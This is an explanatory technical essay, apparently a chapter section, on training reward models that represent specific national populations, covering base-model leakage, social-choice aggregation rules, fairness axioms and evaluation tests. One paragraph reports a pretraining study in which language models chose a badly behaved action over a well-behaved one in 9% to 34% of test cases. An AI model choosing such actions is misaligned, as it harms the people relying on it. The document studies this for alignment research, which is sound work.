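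The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to certain words would favor them in answer to both questions. (Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed no such reversal, so the differences there are harder to interpret.)

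The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, and 0.4 is a medium effect, with a lot of overlap between the two sets of values. Both model families gave high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

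The public Llama-based and Gemma-based models are hard to compare because their training data differed and three of the four Gemma-based models were much larger than any of the Llama-based ones. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. They then trained their own reward models starting from these two models, using the same comparisons and settings for both.

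With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 training steps, and then stayed about the same. With 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, more data left a smaller gap, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even that many didn't close the gap for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values.

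The training runs used small models and tracked one-word answers to a single question, so the figure of 100,000 is only a rough guide. Few populations have close to that many comparisons. Community Alignment has about 47,000 per country on average, and a typical country in PRISM has about 500. But general-purpose datasets probably contain few choices between freedom and love, so comparisons that test a value directly might overcome the base model's influence with much less data. Until then, the base model acts a bit like the overall average in partial pooling, although nobody chose how much weight it gets.

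Other work also suggests that the base model affects the preferences a model has after training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two sets of preference data. They then gave the models scenarios in which someone has to comment on a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. The choice of preference data shifted both models, but Qwen stayed more inclined than Llama to be informative, and the two didn't converge during training.

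Qwen, Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in the text they learned from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed only the text. They pretrained several language models, adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well to one model's training text. These documents made up about 1% of that text. They then gave all the models the same later training. When choosing between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action, the model with the added documents chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

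That experiment shows that the effect of a small change in the text can survive later training, but the text was about AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a country's preferences enter a model through pretraining. The direction of the effect can also be hard to predict. Another model, trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, also ended up making bad choices less often than the model with no added documents.

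Naming the target population in a reward model's prompt doesn't remove the preferences inherited from its base model. Elle added descriptions of target groups to the prompts of existing reward models and found no evidence that this steered them away from their social biases. Removing all leakage from other populations would require a base model trained only on the target population's own writing, but most populations haven't written enough. Some outside influence is also part of a population's real preferences, since New Zealanders, for example, read foreign books and watch foreign films. A realistic aim is to measure leakage, keep it small, and name the base model whenever the population's reward model is published.

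### Splitting shared preferences from individual ones

Isolating the specific component requires a model that represents the shared component explicitly. Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from Eldagla and colleagues, does this for individuals. The score that person u gives to reply y is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for prompt x and reply y, and V contains a few shared reward functions. As in a low-rank model with partial pooling, w̄ is the common set of weights and δ_u is person u's deviation from it. Training penalizes large deviations.

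Suppose a single shared function scores a religious reply 2 and a secular reply 0, and its common weight is 0.2. The score gap is then 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person with no deviation from that weight picks the religious reply 60% of the time. A deviation of +0.5 raises this to 80%, and a deviation of −0.5 lowers it to 35%. Setting every deviation to zero leaves only the shared component. If predictions of new choices then get worse, the deviations had captured real differences between people.

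A method may find no individual differences because it is bad at detecting them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 simulated users with known preferences, all of whom judged replies from the same pool. A user's own fitted weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's weights did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

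In a test on Community Alignment with 200 people and a median of 225 comparisons each, setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations didn't help even without the penalty on them, or among the people with the most data. For people outside the training data, fitting a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%. The shared component did help, with accuracy about 3 percentage points higher than the existing reward model's.

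PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person, with a median of 15 in the test data. To check whether so few were enough, Eldagla and colleagues split the people in PRISM into two groups and planted opposite preferences in their data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong difference with 15 comparisons per person.

### What the null result leaves open

The null result concerns individuals, so countries could still differ. Estimating one deviation for a whole country could use thousands of comparisons, enough to detect a difference too small to see in one person's choices. But if everyone in a country shared a large deviation, the deviations estimated for individuals should have reflected some of it. The result is some evidence against large national differences in these data. For Community Alignment, this evidence is weak because the researchers used only comparisons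 in English, which left out people who answered in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

The method also relies on frozen features, the 4,096 numbers produced by a reward model trained on other people's preferences. Reward Basis Decomposition can change the weights on these numbers but not the numbers themselves. If the earlier training blurred the difference between religious and secular replies, no deviation can restore it. Tests with the planted signals can't detect this problem because Eldagla and colleagues defined those signals using the same numbers.

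The planted differences were also much larger than one would expect between countries. In the PRISM test, the two groups had exactly opposite preferences, and even the weakest planted signal was half the size of the typical overall difference between two replies. Two populations that split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60 would be much harder to tell apart. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have missed individual preferences that were weaker or that the features encode differently. Even among the invented users, it matched only about half to their own tastes.

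"Shared" here means shared within one dataset. The shared component from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model and 70.5% for Community Alignment's own shared component. The two datasets differ in their respondents, prompts and replies, any of which could explain the lower accuracy. Kirk and colleagues cite a similar contrast, in which Reddit users preferred informal replies and PRISM participants disliked them.

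A natural extension is to use one deviation per population instead of one per person. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a similar model, in which traits that everyone values get similar weights in every group and traits that distinguish groups get different weights. Training such a model requires comparisons from several groups, weighted so that the largest group doesn't determine which traits count as shared.

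### Why subtracting a global model isn't enough

A simpler approach is to train a model on the population's comparisons, subtract the global model's scores, and call the remainder the specific component. But the global model may already be trained partly on the population's comparisons. Suppose Americans supply 40% of the global model's comparisons, and their score gap in favor of religious replies is 1.0 larger than everyone else's. The global model's gap will then be roughly 0.4 larger than it would be without them, so subtraction leaves a difference of only about 0.6. In general, subtraction understates a population's difference from everyone else by about the population's share of the data. The error is trivial for New Zealand but large for the United States. Training the global model without the population's comparisons avoids most of this error, although the base model will still have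 learned from the population's writing.

Subtracting the global model's scores from the population model's removes the preferences that the two models share but keeps the errors. Suppose the population's model gives a score gap of 1.4 between two responses, with a standard error of 0.3, and the global model gives 1.2 with almost no error. The 1.4 is a fairly reliable estimate, but the difference of 0.2 still has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative.

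Differences in consistency can also look like differences in taste, as they may have in the health valuations from Malaysia and Singapore. If New Zealanders wanted the same things as everyone else but chose less consistently, a reward gap of 2 between two options in the global model might shrink to 1 in theirs. Subtracting the global gap from theirs would then leave −1, as if New Zealanders disliked what everyone else likes.

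SCPO has a similar problem because it collects the individual choices that contradict the global model. If a population agrees with the global model exactly, and the model predicts that 70% of people will choose a certain reply, the other 30% of choices will still count as disagreements. Oh and colleagues call their set of disagreements a measurement convenience and warn against treating it as a country's authentic cultural values, which they say would take ethnographic research to establish.

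Where people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the remainder can also reflect differences in topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with two simulated groups, one judging replies by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, three kinds of reward model predicted the group's preferences on the other type with just under 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the groups' prompts became more mixed.

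Subtracting the models' internal weights instead of their scores is even less reliable. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment respondents into two random halves and fitted a shared component to each. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Yet the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.92, and each model predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own model did. Comparing weights would therefore have suggested a large difference between two random halves of the same group.

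A real difference can still be hard to describe. To test whether a shared component favors repetition, for example, researchers have a language model write repetitive and non-repetitive replies and check which way the scores move. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write these examples from identical instructions, the resulting directions for repetition partly opposed each other (cosine −0.25). A finding that people in some country dislike repetitive replies could therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

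### Checks a developer can run

Training several base models on the same comparisons is a practical way to detect leakage from pretraining. If one resulting model predicts that 62% of New Zealanders prefer the religious reply and another predicts 45%, the comparisons don't determine the answer, and the difference comes from the base models. Agreement is less informative, because base models learn from much of the same web text and may share its biases. Changing the pretraining text would be a more direct test, but each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

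Leakage from a global model or pooled data is easier to test directly. The developer can reverse outsiders' choices between religious and secular replies, retrain everything that used those choices, and measure how much the New Zealand model's predictions change. A large change means that New Zealanders' own comparisons had little influence on how the model ranks these replies.

A developer can use matched prompts to check whether a difference between populations comes only from topic. Respondents in each population judge the same set of replies to the same prompts, and the replies to each prompt have to differ enough from one another to reveal a preference. If a difference found with prompts that respondents wrote themselves disappears with matched prompts, it probably came from what people asked. The developer should still keep some respondent-written prompts for testing, since a chatbot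 for New Zealand will get New Zealanders' questions.

Planting a known difference in the data shows how small a difference the procedure can detect. A developer can take real comparisons, pick half the respondents at random, and change some of their choices so that they pick the shorter reply 60% of the time instead of 50%. The full procedure should then recover that difference. If it can't, finding no difference between two countries doesn't rule out one of that size. Changing people's choices, instead of the numbers inside a model, also tests whether the features can represent the preference.

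Cross-population tests provide a control that the SCPO experiments lacked. The developer uses the New Zealand model to predict Canadians' choices and the Canadian model to predict New Zealanders'. If both models predict New Zealanders' choices equally well, any gain over the global model probably isn't specific to New Zealand. Repeating the test with shuffled country labels shows how large a gap between the models can arise by chance, which matters with test sets as small as SCPO's.

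## Combining several populations in one model

A company that has comparisons from several populations may still want to use one chatbot for everyone. It then needs a rule for turning conflicting preferences into one set of scores. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, offers many such rules, and they often give different results.

The grieving user from the earlier example could receive one of three replies. Reply A affirms the user's faith. Reply B assumes no faith but mentions that many people find help in prayer. Reply C is entirely secular. Group 1, with 60% of the population, ranks them A > B > C. Group 2, with the other 40%, ranks them B > C > A. So 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

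### Pooled training works like a Borda count

Suppose the developer pools all the comparisons and each pair appears equally often. A reply's expected wins are the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 for C. Bradley–Terry training ranks the replies by expected wins, so B comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

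This happens because three scores can't match all three shares. A lead of 0.4 for A over both other replies would fit the two 60% majorities, but it would give B and C equal scores, although everyone prefers B to C. Training instead produces scores of about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C, for which each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual total. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With the settings from the earlier example about loss, the chatbot would give B more than 99% of the time.

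*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled preferences generally ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score based on how often people prefer an option to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models only approximate this, because one network scores every reply.

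A Borda winner depends on which other options are available. Nobody ranks reply C first, but including it makes B the winner instead of A. If the developer never shows anyone C, people compare only A and B, A leads by 0.4, and the chatbot gives A almost every time.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the candidates include three paraphrases of B, and people split evenly between the four versions of B. A's expected wins rise to 3.0, while each version of B gets 2.9, so A comes first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a natural problem for language models, which tend to write the same answer in many forms. They describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues that gives a reply less weight when many others are similar to it, which requires the developer to decide how to measure similarity.

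Some developers unintentionally avoid the Borda count by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before training. This favors the reply that the majority prefers in the most pairs, which is A.

### How much people care

Neither method accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose group 1 values A at 1 and C at 0, while group 2 values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. If group 1 values B at 0.8, B's average value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, above A's 0.6. If group 1 values B at only 0.1, B's average is 0.46 and A is better. A and B have equal averages when group 1 values B at one third.

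If people always pick the reply they value more, their comparisons don't show how much more they value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of replies by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

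Pooled training usually ranks replies by their average value if each person's departures from that average are independent random noise with the same distribution for every reply. This assumption may be reasonable for small differences in taste about wording, but it fails when one group cares intensely about one kind of reply.

Health economists can average people's valuations because, by convention, the difference between being dead and being in full health counts the same for every respondent. Nobody has shown that this difference matters equally to a healthy 25-year-old and a 90-year-old who feels ready to die.

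Reward models have no such fixed points. A developer could set each person's best reply to 1 and worst to 0, as in the example, but which reply is worst depends on which replies are on the list. If group 1 values B at 0.8 and the developer removes C, B becomes group 1's worst reply and drops to 0. A then beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, although nobody's preferences have changed. An empty reply might serve as a fixed 0 for everyone, but it is hard to think of a reply for a fixed 1.

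Averaging the scores of separately trained national models doesn't solve this either, because a population that chose less consistently would have less influence on the average even if it cared just as much.

Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that with a single comparison per person, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one split between strong opposing views. They cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons or for the best of three replies can reveal the mix of preferences. Response times may also contain some information about how much people care.

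### Other rules on the same example

Instead of maximizing the average, a developer can try to protect whoever does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward function for each group and train one language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. If the model must always give the same reply, it gives B, because A is worth nothing to group 2 and C nothing to group 1. But a language model can vary its replies. If group 1 values B at 0.1, giving A 47% of the time and B 53% provides both groups with about 0.53. (This ignores the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

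This rule depends even more on a common scale than averaging does. Adding 1 to all of group 2's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes group 1 look worse off for every response, so the rule switches to A. Before using the rule on learned rewards, a developer has to justify the zero point of each group's scores. *MPO* (2025) reports practical problems too: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive.

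Group-robust training fits one reward model to minimize the largest prediction penalty of any group. This protects groups against bad predictions, which is different from protecting them against bad replies, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In the example, it gives the same scores as pooled training with both groups weighted equally, so B comes first by about 0.8.

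Separate models avoid the conflict by giving A to group 1 and B to group 2. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble, which Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025, preserves the disagreement without group labels. Here it would contain one reward function that ranks A > B > C, weighted 60%, and another that ranks B > C > A, weighted 40%. If the chatbot draws one at random for each user using these weights, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

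The table shows the average value of each result, with the worse-off group's value in parentheses.

| Rule | Chatbot's reply | If group 1 values B at 0.8 | If group 1 values B at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or group-robust training | B | 0.88 (0.80) | 0.46 (0.10) |
| Highest average value | B, then A | 0.88 (0.80) | 0.60 (0) |
| Majority | A | 0.60 (0) | 0.60 (0) |
| Worst-off group | Mix of A and B | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.53 (0.53) |
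| Separate models | A for group 1, B for group 2 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Ensemble with random draw | A 60%, B 40% | 0.71 (0.40) | 0.54 (0.40) |

Separate models do best, but only because the example assumes that the developer knows each user's group. The random draw never produces the highest average, since it often gives people the other group's favorite. The ensemble works better if users can choose between its replies.

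An ensemble can have fewer functions than there are people. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the shares, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many functions. Finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally infeasible, so in practice they add functions one at a time, training each on the remaining error. The functions needn't correspond to real groups. Only one mixture fits the shares in this example, but in general many do, and we can't tell from the comparisons which is real.

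They also show that a developer can remove functions with extreme views and still match the shares fairly well. This is a sensible precaution against a function that endorses cruelty, but it could also remove a function that represents a minority. If group 2 were only 10% of the population, its function would disagree with a randomly chosen person nine times as often as group 1's would, and could easily count as an outlier.

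### Conditions a fair rule should meet

Social choice theorists often judge rules for combining preferences by axioms, conditions that any acceptable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the model gives the preferred reply a higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, the model produces that ranking.

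Pooled training violates the second axiom in the three-reply example. It ranks the replies B > A > C, although the majority on every pair agrees with the ranking A > B > C. It satisfies the first axiom here because B scores above C, and it always satisfies that axiom if the model can give each reply any score.

That guarantee does not hold for linear reward models, which represent each reply by fixed features and learn only a weight for each feature. Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training and a wide class of similar methods can violate both axioms for these models, even with everyone's complete rankings.

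A model trained on several groups can contradict a preference they all share. Suppose replies have two features, x and y, and one group values a reply at x + y while the other values it at −x. With suitable candidates and group sizes, disagreements over x dominate training, and the model learns to score x alone. If one reply is slightly lower on x than another and higher on y by twice that amount, both groups prefer it, but the model gives it a lower score.

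A more flexible model doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that the failure can persist for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. For linear rewards, they guaranteed Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions if the comparisons covered all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two replies was the same in every pair, though majority consistency could still fail. The result is idealized, but it suggests that choosing better comparisons may help more than using a larger model.

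Other methods are designed to satisfy the axioms. Ge and colleagues rank replies by how many majority contests they win. They then put first the highest-ranked reply that a linear model can place there, and fill each later position the same way, while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming to find scores that satisfy both axioms and two others about overall winners. Both methods would rank the example A > B > C.

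Violating the first axiom may matter little when the "voters" are thousands of people, who rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the voters are a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. It should also matter when they are a few national reward models. If all seven countries' models prefer the same reply, a combined model that ranks another reply above it is hard to defend.

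### How much value a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average value a method can lose, which axioms do not capture. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. In the table, majority rule gives 0.60 when B would have given 0.88, a ratio of 1.47. Pooled training gives 0.46 when A would have given 0.60, a ratio of 1.30.

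The analysis assumes that each person assigns replies values between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to k times those values. A higher k makes choices more consistent. When k is 5, a person picks the reply they value more 99% of the time if the two values differ by 1, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

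(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited people. At k = 5 this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons give no information about which reply has the highest average value. Suppose 11% of people value one special reply at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 89% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.05. At k = 5, every pair then splits about evenly, even though the special reply's average value is 0.11 and the others' is 0.044. The minority cares 20 times as much, but choice probabilities can't exceed 100%, so its members' choices are only about eight times as far from an even split as the majority's.

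Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without using scores. It trains a language model so that, on average, no other permitted model's replies would beat its own in a vote. In the example, the trained model would always give A, which beats both other replies. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the model gives each reply some of the time.

Pooled training has a weaker guarantee. If nothing restricts how far the language model can move from its starting point, distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 at k = 5, and for large k the worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's. Developers normally restrict this movement, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with k. This can happen when most comparisons involve a reply that the language model rarely writes, because the scores then fit those comparisons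 at the expense of the replies it does write. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such extreme losses are possible when the comparisons come from the starting model.

These bounds are for a single prompt and the worst possible population, so typical losses should be much smaller. They also assume a common scale from 0 to 1, which reward models lack.

A model can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping ones such as women and people over 65. Their method gives each user a mix of replies that depends on the user's groups, without needing a separate model for every combination of groups. The number of comparisons it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but also depends on the size of the smallest group.

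The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The worst-served of six groups had a distortion of 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Even serving a random coffee did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised the overall average but made several groups worse off. The researchers had seen some of the data before choosing the groups, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

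### Weighting the groups

All these results depend on the groups' weights. By default, a group's weight in pooled training is its share of the comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the less weight a group has and the more distinctive its preferences are, the further a pooled model must be from the model that would suit that group. In their test, a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The resulting language model learned to write positive reviews but not short ones.

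Weighting by headcount treats every person equally, which is the natural choice within one country. Across countries, it can make small ones irrelevant, since India would outweigh New Zealand by more than 250 to 1. Weighting countries equally protects New Zealand but counts each New Zealander as much as more than 250 Indians. In the example, weighting the groups equally turns the majority vote between A and B into a tie, and B then has the higher average value even if group 1 values it at only 0.1. Pooled training ranks A first only if group 1's weight exceeds two thirds.

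A third option is to weight people by their stake in the answer. If 30% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 have recently lost someone, group 2 makes up 57% of the bereaved, most of whom prefer B. This seems fairer for a reply that only grieving people will receive. But stakes are harder to measure than headcounts, and anyone who would benefit from a larger weight has a reason to overstate their stake. A developer can at least publish the results under several weightings and show which replies change.

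### Incentives to misreport

People who understand the Borda count may be able to get a better result by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of the rule, so pooled reward models share it.

Suppose group 1 pretends to rank the replies A > C > B. B's expected wins fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's rise to 1.0, so A comes first with 1.2. A would come first even if only just over a third of group 1 lied. Group 2 can respond by claiming to prefer C > B > A, which gives C 1.4 wins and puts it first, even though everyone in both groups prefers B to C.

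Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Majority rule doesn't reward lying in this example, but every rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance or letting one person decide can reward it in some cases. Asking for strength of feeling makes lying easier, since group 1 could rate B at 0. A rule that protects the worst-off group rewards people for exaggerating how unhappy they are.

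Hired respondents probably have little reason to misreport their preferences, because they don't know how others will answer and may never use the chatbot. The risk is greater when a developer trains on feedback from users, who can organize. Separate models for each population reduce the incentive, because people who lie about their preferences then mostly harm their own group.

### Juries of reward models

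Developers can also leave the conflict unresolved during training and hold a vote each time the chatbot answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of personal reward models. A language model writes several different replies, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The jurors share a few reward functions and differ only in their weights, as in LoRe, so adding a juror only requires fitting new weights. Anyone can inspect the votes, and developers can change the jury or the voting rule without retraining.

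Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral values she set by hand. Juries of 30 chose replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The four rules picked the same reply in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but on one question out of three when the jury mixed all three centuries.

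On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first choices usually picked the 16th-century jury's favorite, while the Borda count and the rule that counts majority contests usually picked the 20th-century jury's. The winner also varied from one mixed jury to another. On marriage, the most frequent winner under simple first-choice voting won in only 47% of the juries Freedman drew, so juries of 30 may be too small for a divided population.

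Freedman would recruit new jurors regularly and retire old ones after a fixed number of rounds so that the jury keeps up with changing values. If values shift by at most δ per round and jurors serve for five rounds, outdated jurors add at most 2δ to the jury's error. Longer service allows a larger jury but makes it more out of date.

The jury approach is weakest in its models of individual jurors. In Freedman's simulations, people's preferences fit the six values exactly, and models trained on 20 comparisons each ordered 86% to 91% of pairs correctly. But on real data, Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights added almost nothing to a shared model. A jury of such models would agree nearly every time, so voting would make little difference. Using one well-trained model per population as a juror, with weights set by one of the rules above, seems more promising.

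### One compromise model or several

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone. A hospital leaflet on bereavement can't affirm faith for some readers and leave it out for others, and a forum needs one rule for removing posts. With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to guess each user's religion, and many users would resent such guesses. In their work on ensembles, Halpern and colleagues write that extreme personalization can create echo chambers.

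The Borda count is a defensible rule for such cases because it tends to favor replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. If group 1 values B at 0.8, B is an excellent compromise. But Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the rule can favor bland replies over distinctive ones. If group 1 values B at only 0.1, 60% of people get a reply they barely value, and the developer cannot tell this from the comparisons.

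A private conversation rarely requires a compromise between different groups' preferences. If users can say which kind of reply they want, separate models or an ensemble can give each group the kind it prefers. This only makes sense where the populations really differ.

A developer who needs a single model can first check where pooling the data hides a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each reply a range of scores, which is wider when people disagree about it. When they combined data from raters judging helpfulness with data from raters judging harmlessness, the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% for the separate datasets. The developer can then keep each group's comparisons separate and apply several rules to the disputed prompts. If every rule picks the same reply to a prompt, the choice of rule doesn't matter for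 that prompt. If the rules pick different replies, the developer should ask people how much they care before choosing a rule.

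## Testing whether the model represents the population it names

A reward model trained on New Zealanders' comparisons can predict most New Zealanders' choices without having learned anything particular to them, because people almost everywhere prefer a reply that answers the question. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents New Zealanders in particular. The developer also has to compare the model with models of other populations, with the actual split of opinion among New Zealanders, and with the views of subgroups.

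### New people, not just new comparisons

The usual test holds back some comparisons from training and counts how many the model predicts correctly. If the developer chooses these comparisons at random, most respondents will have comparisons in both training and the test. The model can then score well by learning individual habits, such as one person's preference for long replies. In PRISM, random selection could even put one turn of a conversation in training and another in the test. Oh and colleagues avoided this by putting all of each participant's comparisons in either training or the test.

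Suppose the model correctly predicts 68% of new comparisons from people in its training data, but 61% of comparisons from other New Zealanders. Only the 61% is evidence of how well the model predicts the preferences of New Zealanders in general.

With 30 respondents, holding back five leaves a very small test. The developer can instead leave out one person at a time, train on the other 29, predict the missing person's choices, and average the results over 30 runs. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with eight public reward models in place of users. Its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method would predict the choices of people, who don't always give the same answer to the same comparison.

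Some of the test prompts should be new too, since a chatbot will get questions that nobody asked in the study. Wu and Bodhwani point out that doing well on new questions doesn't show that a model will do well with new groups or at later dates.

No model will predict individual choices with close to 100% accuracy, because people within a population disagree. If New Zealanders split 65% to 35% on every pair of replies, a model that knows only their nationality can be right at most 65% of the time, so 61% is a good result, though it would be poor if they split 90% to 10%. The developer can estimate this maximum from pairs that many people have judged.

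### Every model on every population

The cross-population test described earlier can cover every population in one table that shows how well each model predicts each population's choices. The figures below are invented, and each gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for people outside the training data.

| Model | New Zealanders | Canadians | Mexicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 58 | 61 | 55 |
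| New Zealand | 63 | 65 | 58 |
| Canada | 63 | 66 | 58 |
| Mexico | 60 | 62 | 64 |

The New Zealand model predicts New Zealanders' choices 5 points better than the global model does, but the Canadian model does exactly as well, so the gain isn't specific to New Zealand. The Mexican model predicts Mexicans' choices 6 points better than the other two national models do, so it has learned something about Mexicans, or at least about the prompts they wrote.

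The fair comparison is between models in the same column. The New Zealand model is more accurate for Canadians than for New Zealanders, but the global model is too, so Canadians' choices are probably just easier to predict. The national models also need equal amounts of training data. Otherwise, the model trained on the most data may be the most accurate in every column.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind, in language models rather than reward models. After fine-tuning for Germany, the match to people's answers about happiness improved in 37.5% of comparisons for Germany (18 of 48) and 38.0% for the other countries. On average, the match became slightly worse for both Germany and the other countries. Fine-tuning for Mexico also improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons for Mexico.

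Data from a country itself can still improve predictions. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes models that predict attitudes to AI in 24 countries from people's other survey answers. Models fitted to a country's own data had an average AUC of 0.731, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while models fitted to the other 23 countries averaged 0.654. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the models fitted to other countries scored below 0.55, so they were nearly useless there.

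A real difference between populations can look small in the table. Suppose most New Zealanders and most Canadians prefer opposite replies, each by 60% to 40%, on one in every 20 pairs, and agree on the rest. On the pairs where they differ, a perfect New Zealand model would correctly predict 60% of New Zealanders' choices, and a perfect Canadian model would correctly predict 40%. Averaged over all pairs, that 20-point advantage shrinks to 1 point.

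The developer should therefore also report results for just the pairs where the two models predict different choices. Finding these pairs doesn't require looking at anyone's answers, so the test is fairer than one on SCPO's "distinctive" comparisons, which the global model gets wrong by definition.

### Matching the split of opinion

Accuracy depends only on which reply the model ranks higher. If 60% of New Zealanders prefer reply X, a model that predicts 60% and a model that predicts 95% are both 60% accurate. The Bradley–Terry loss used in training distinguishes them, averaging 0.67 per comparison for the first model and 1.23 for the second. Developers should report this loss alongside accuracy, measured on people whose comparisons were not used in training.

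For questions with several answers, a simple measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real shares. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a group splits 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent. The distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts a zero share for an answer that one person in ten chose. Such answers are worth listing separately.

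Wu and Bodhwani also warn that models can flatten or exaggerate differences between countries. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer X, predictions of 52% and 48% shrink the 20-point difference to 4 points, while predictions of 68% and 32% widen it to 36. Both pairs of predictions are off by 8 points in each country.

The real shares are estimates too. If opinion is evenly split, a random sample of 100 people misses the true share by about 4 points on average, so even a perfect model would appear about 4 points off.

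### Errors that cancel out

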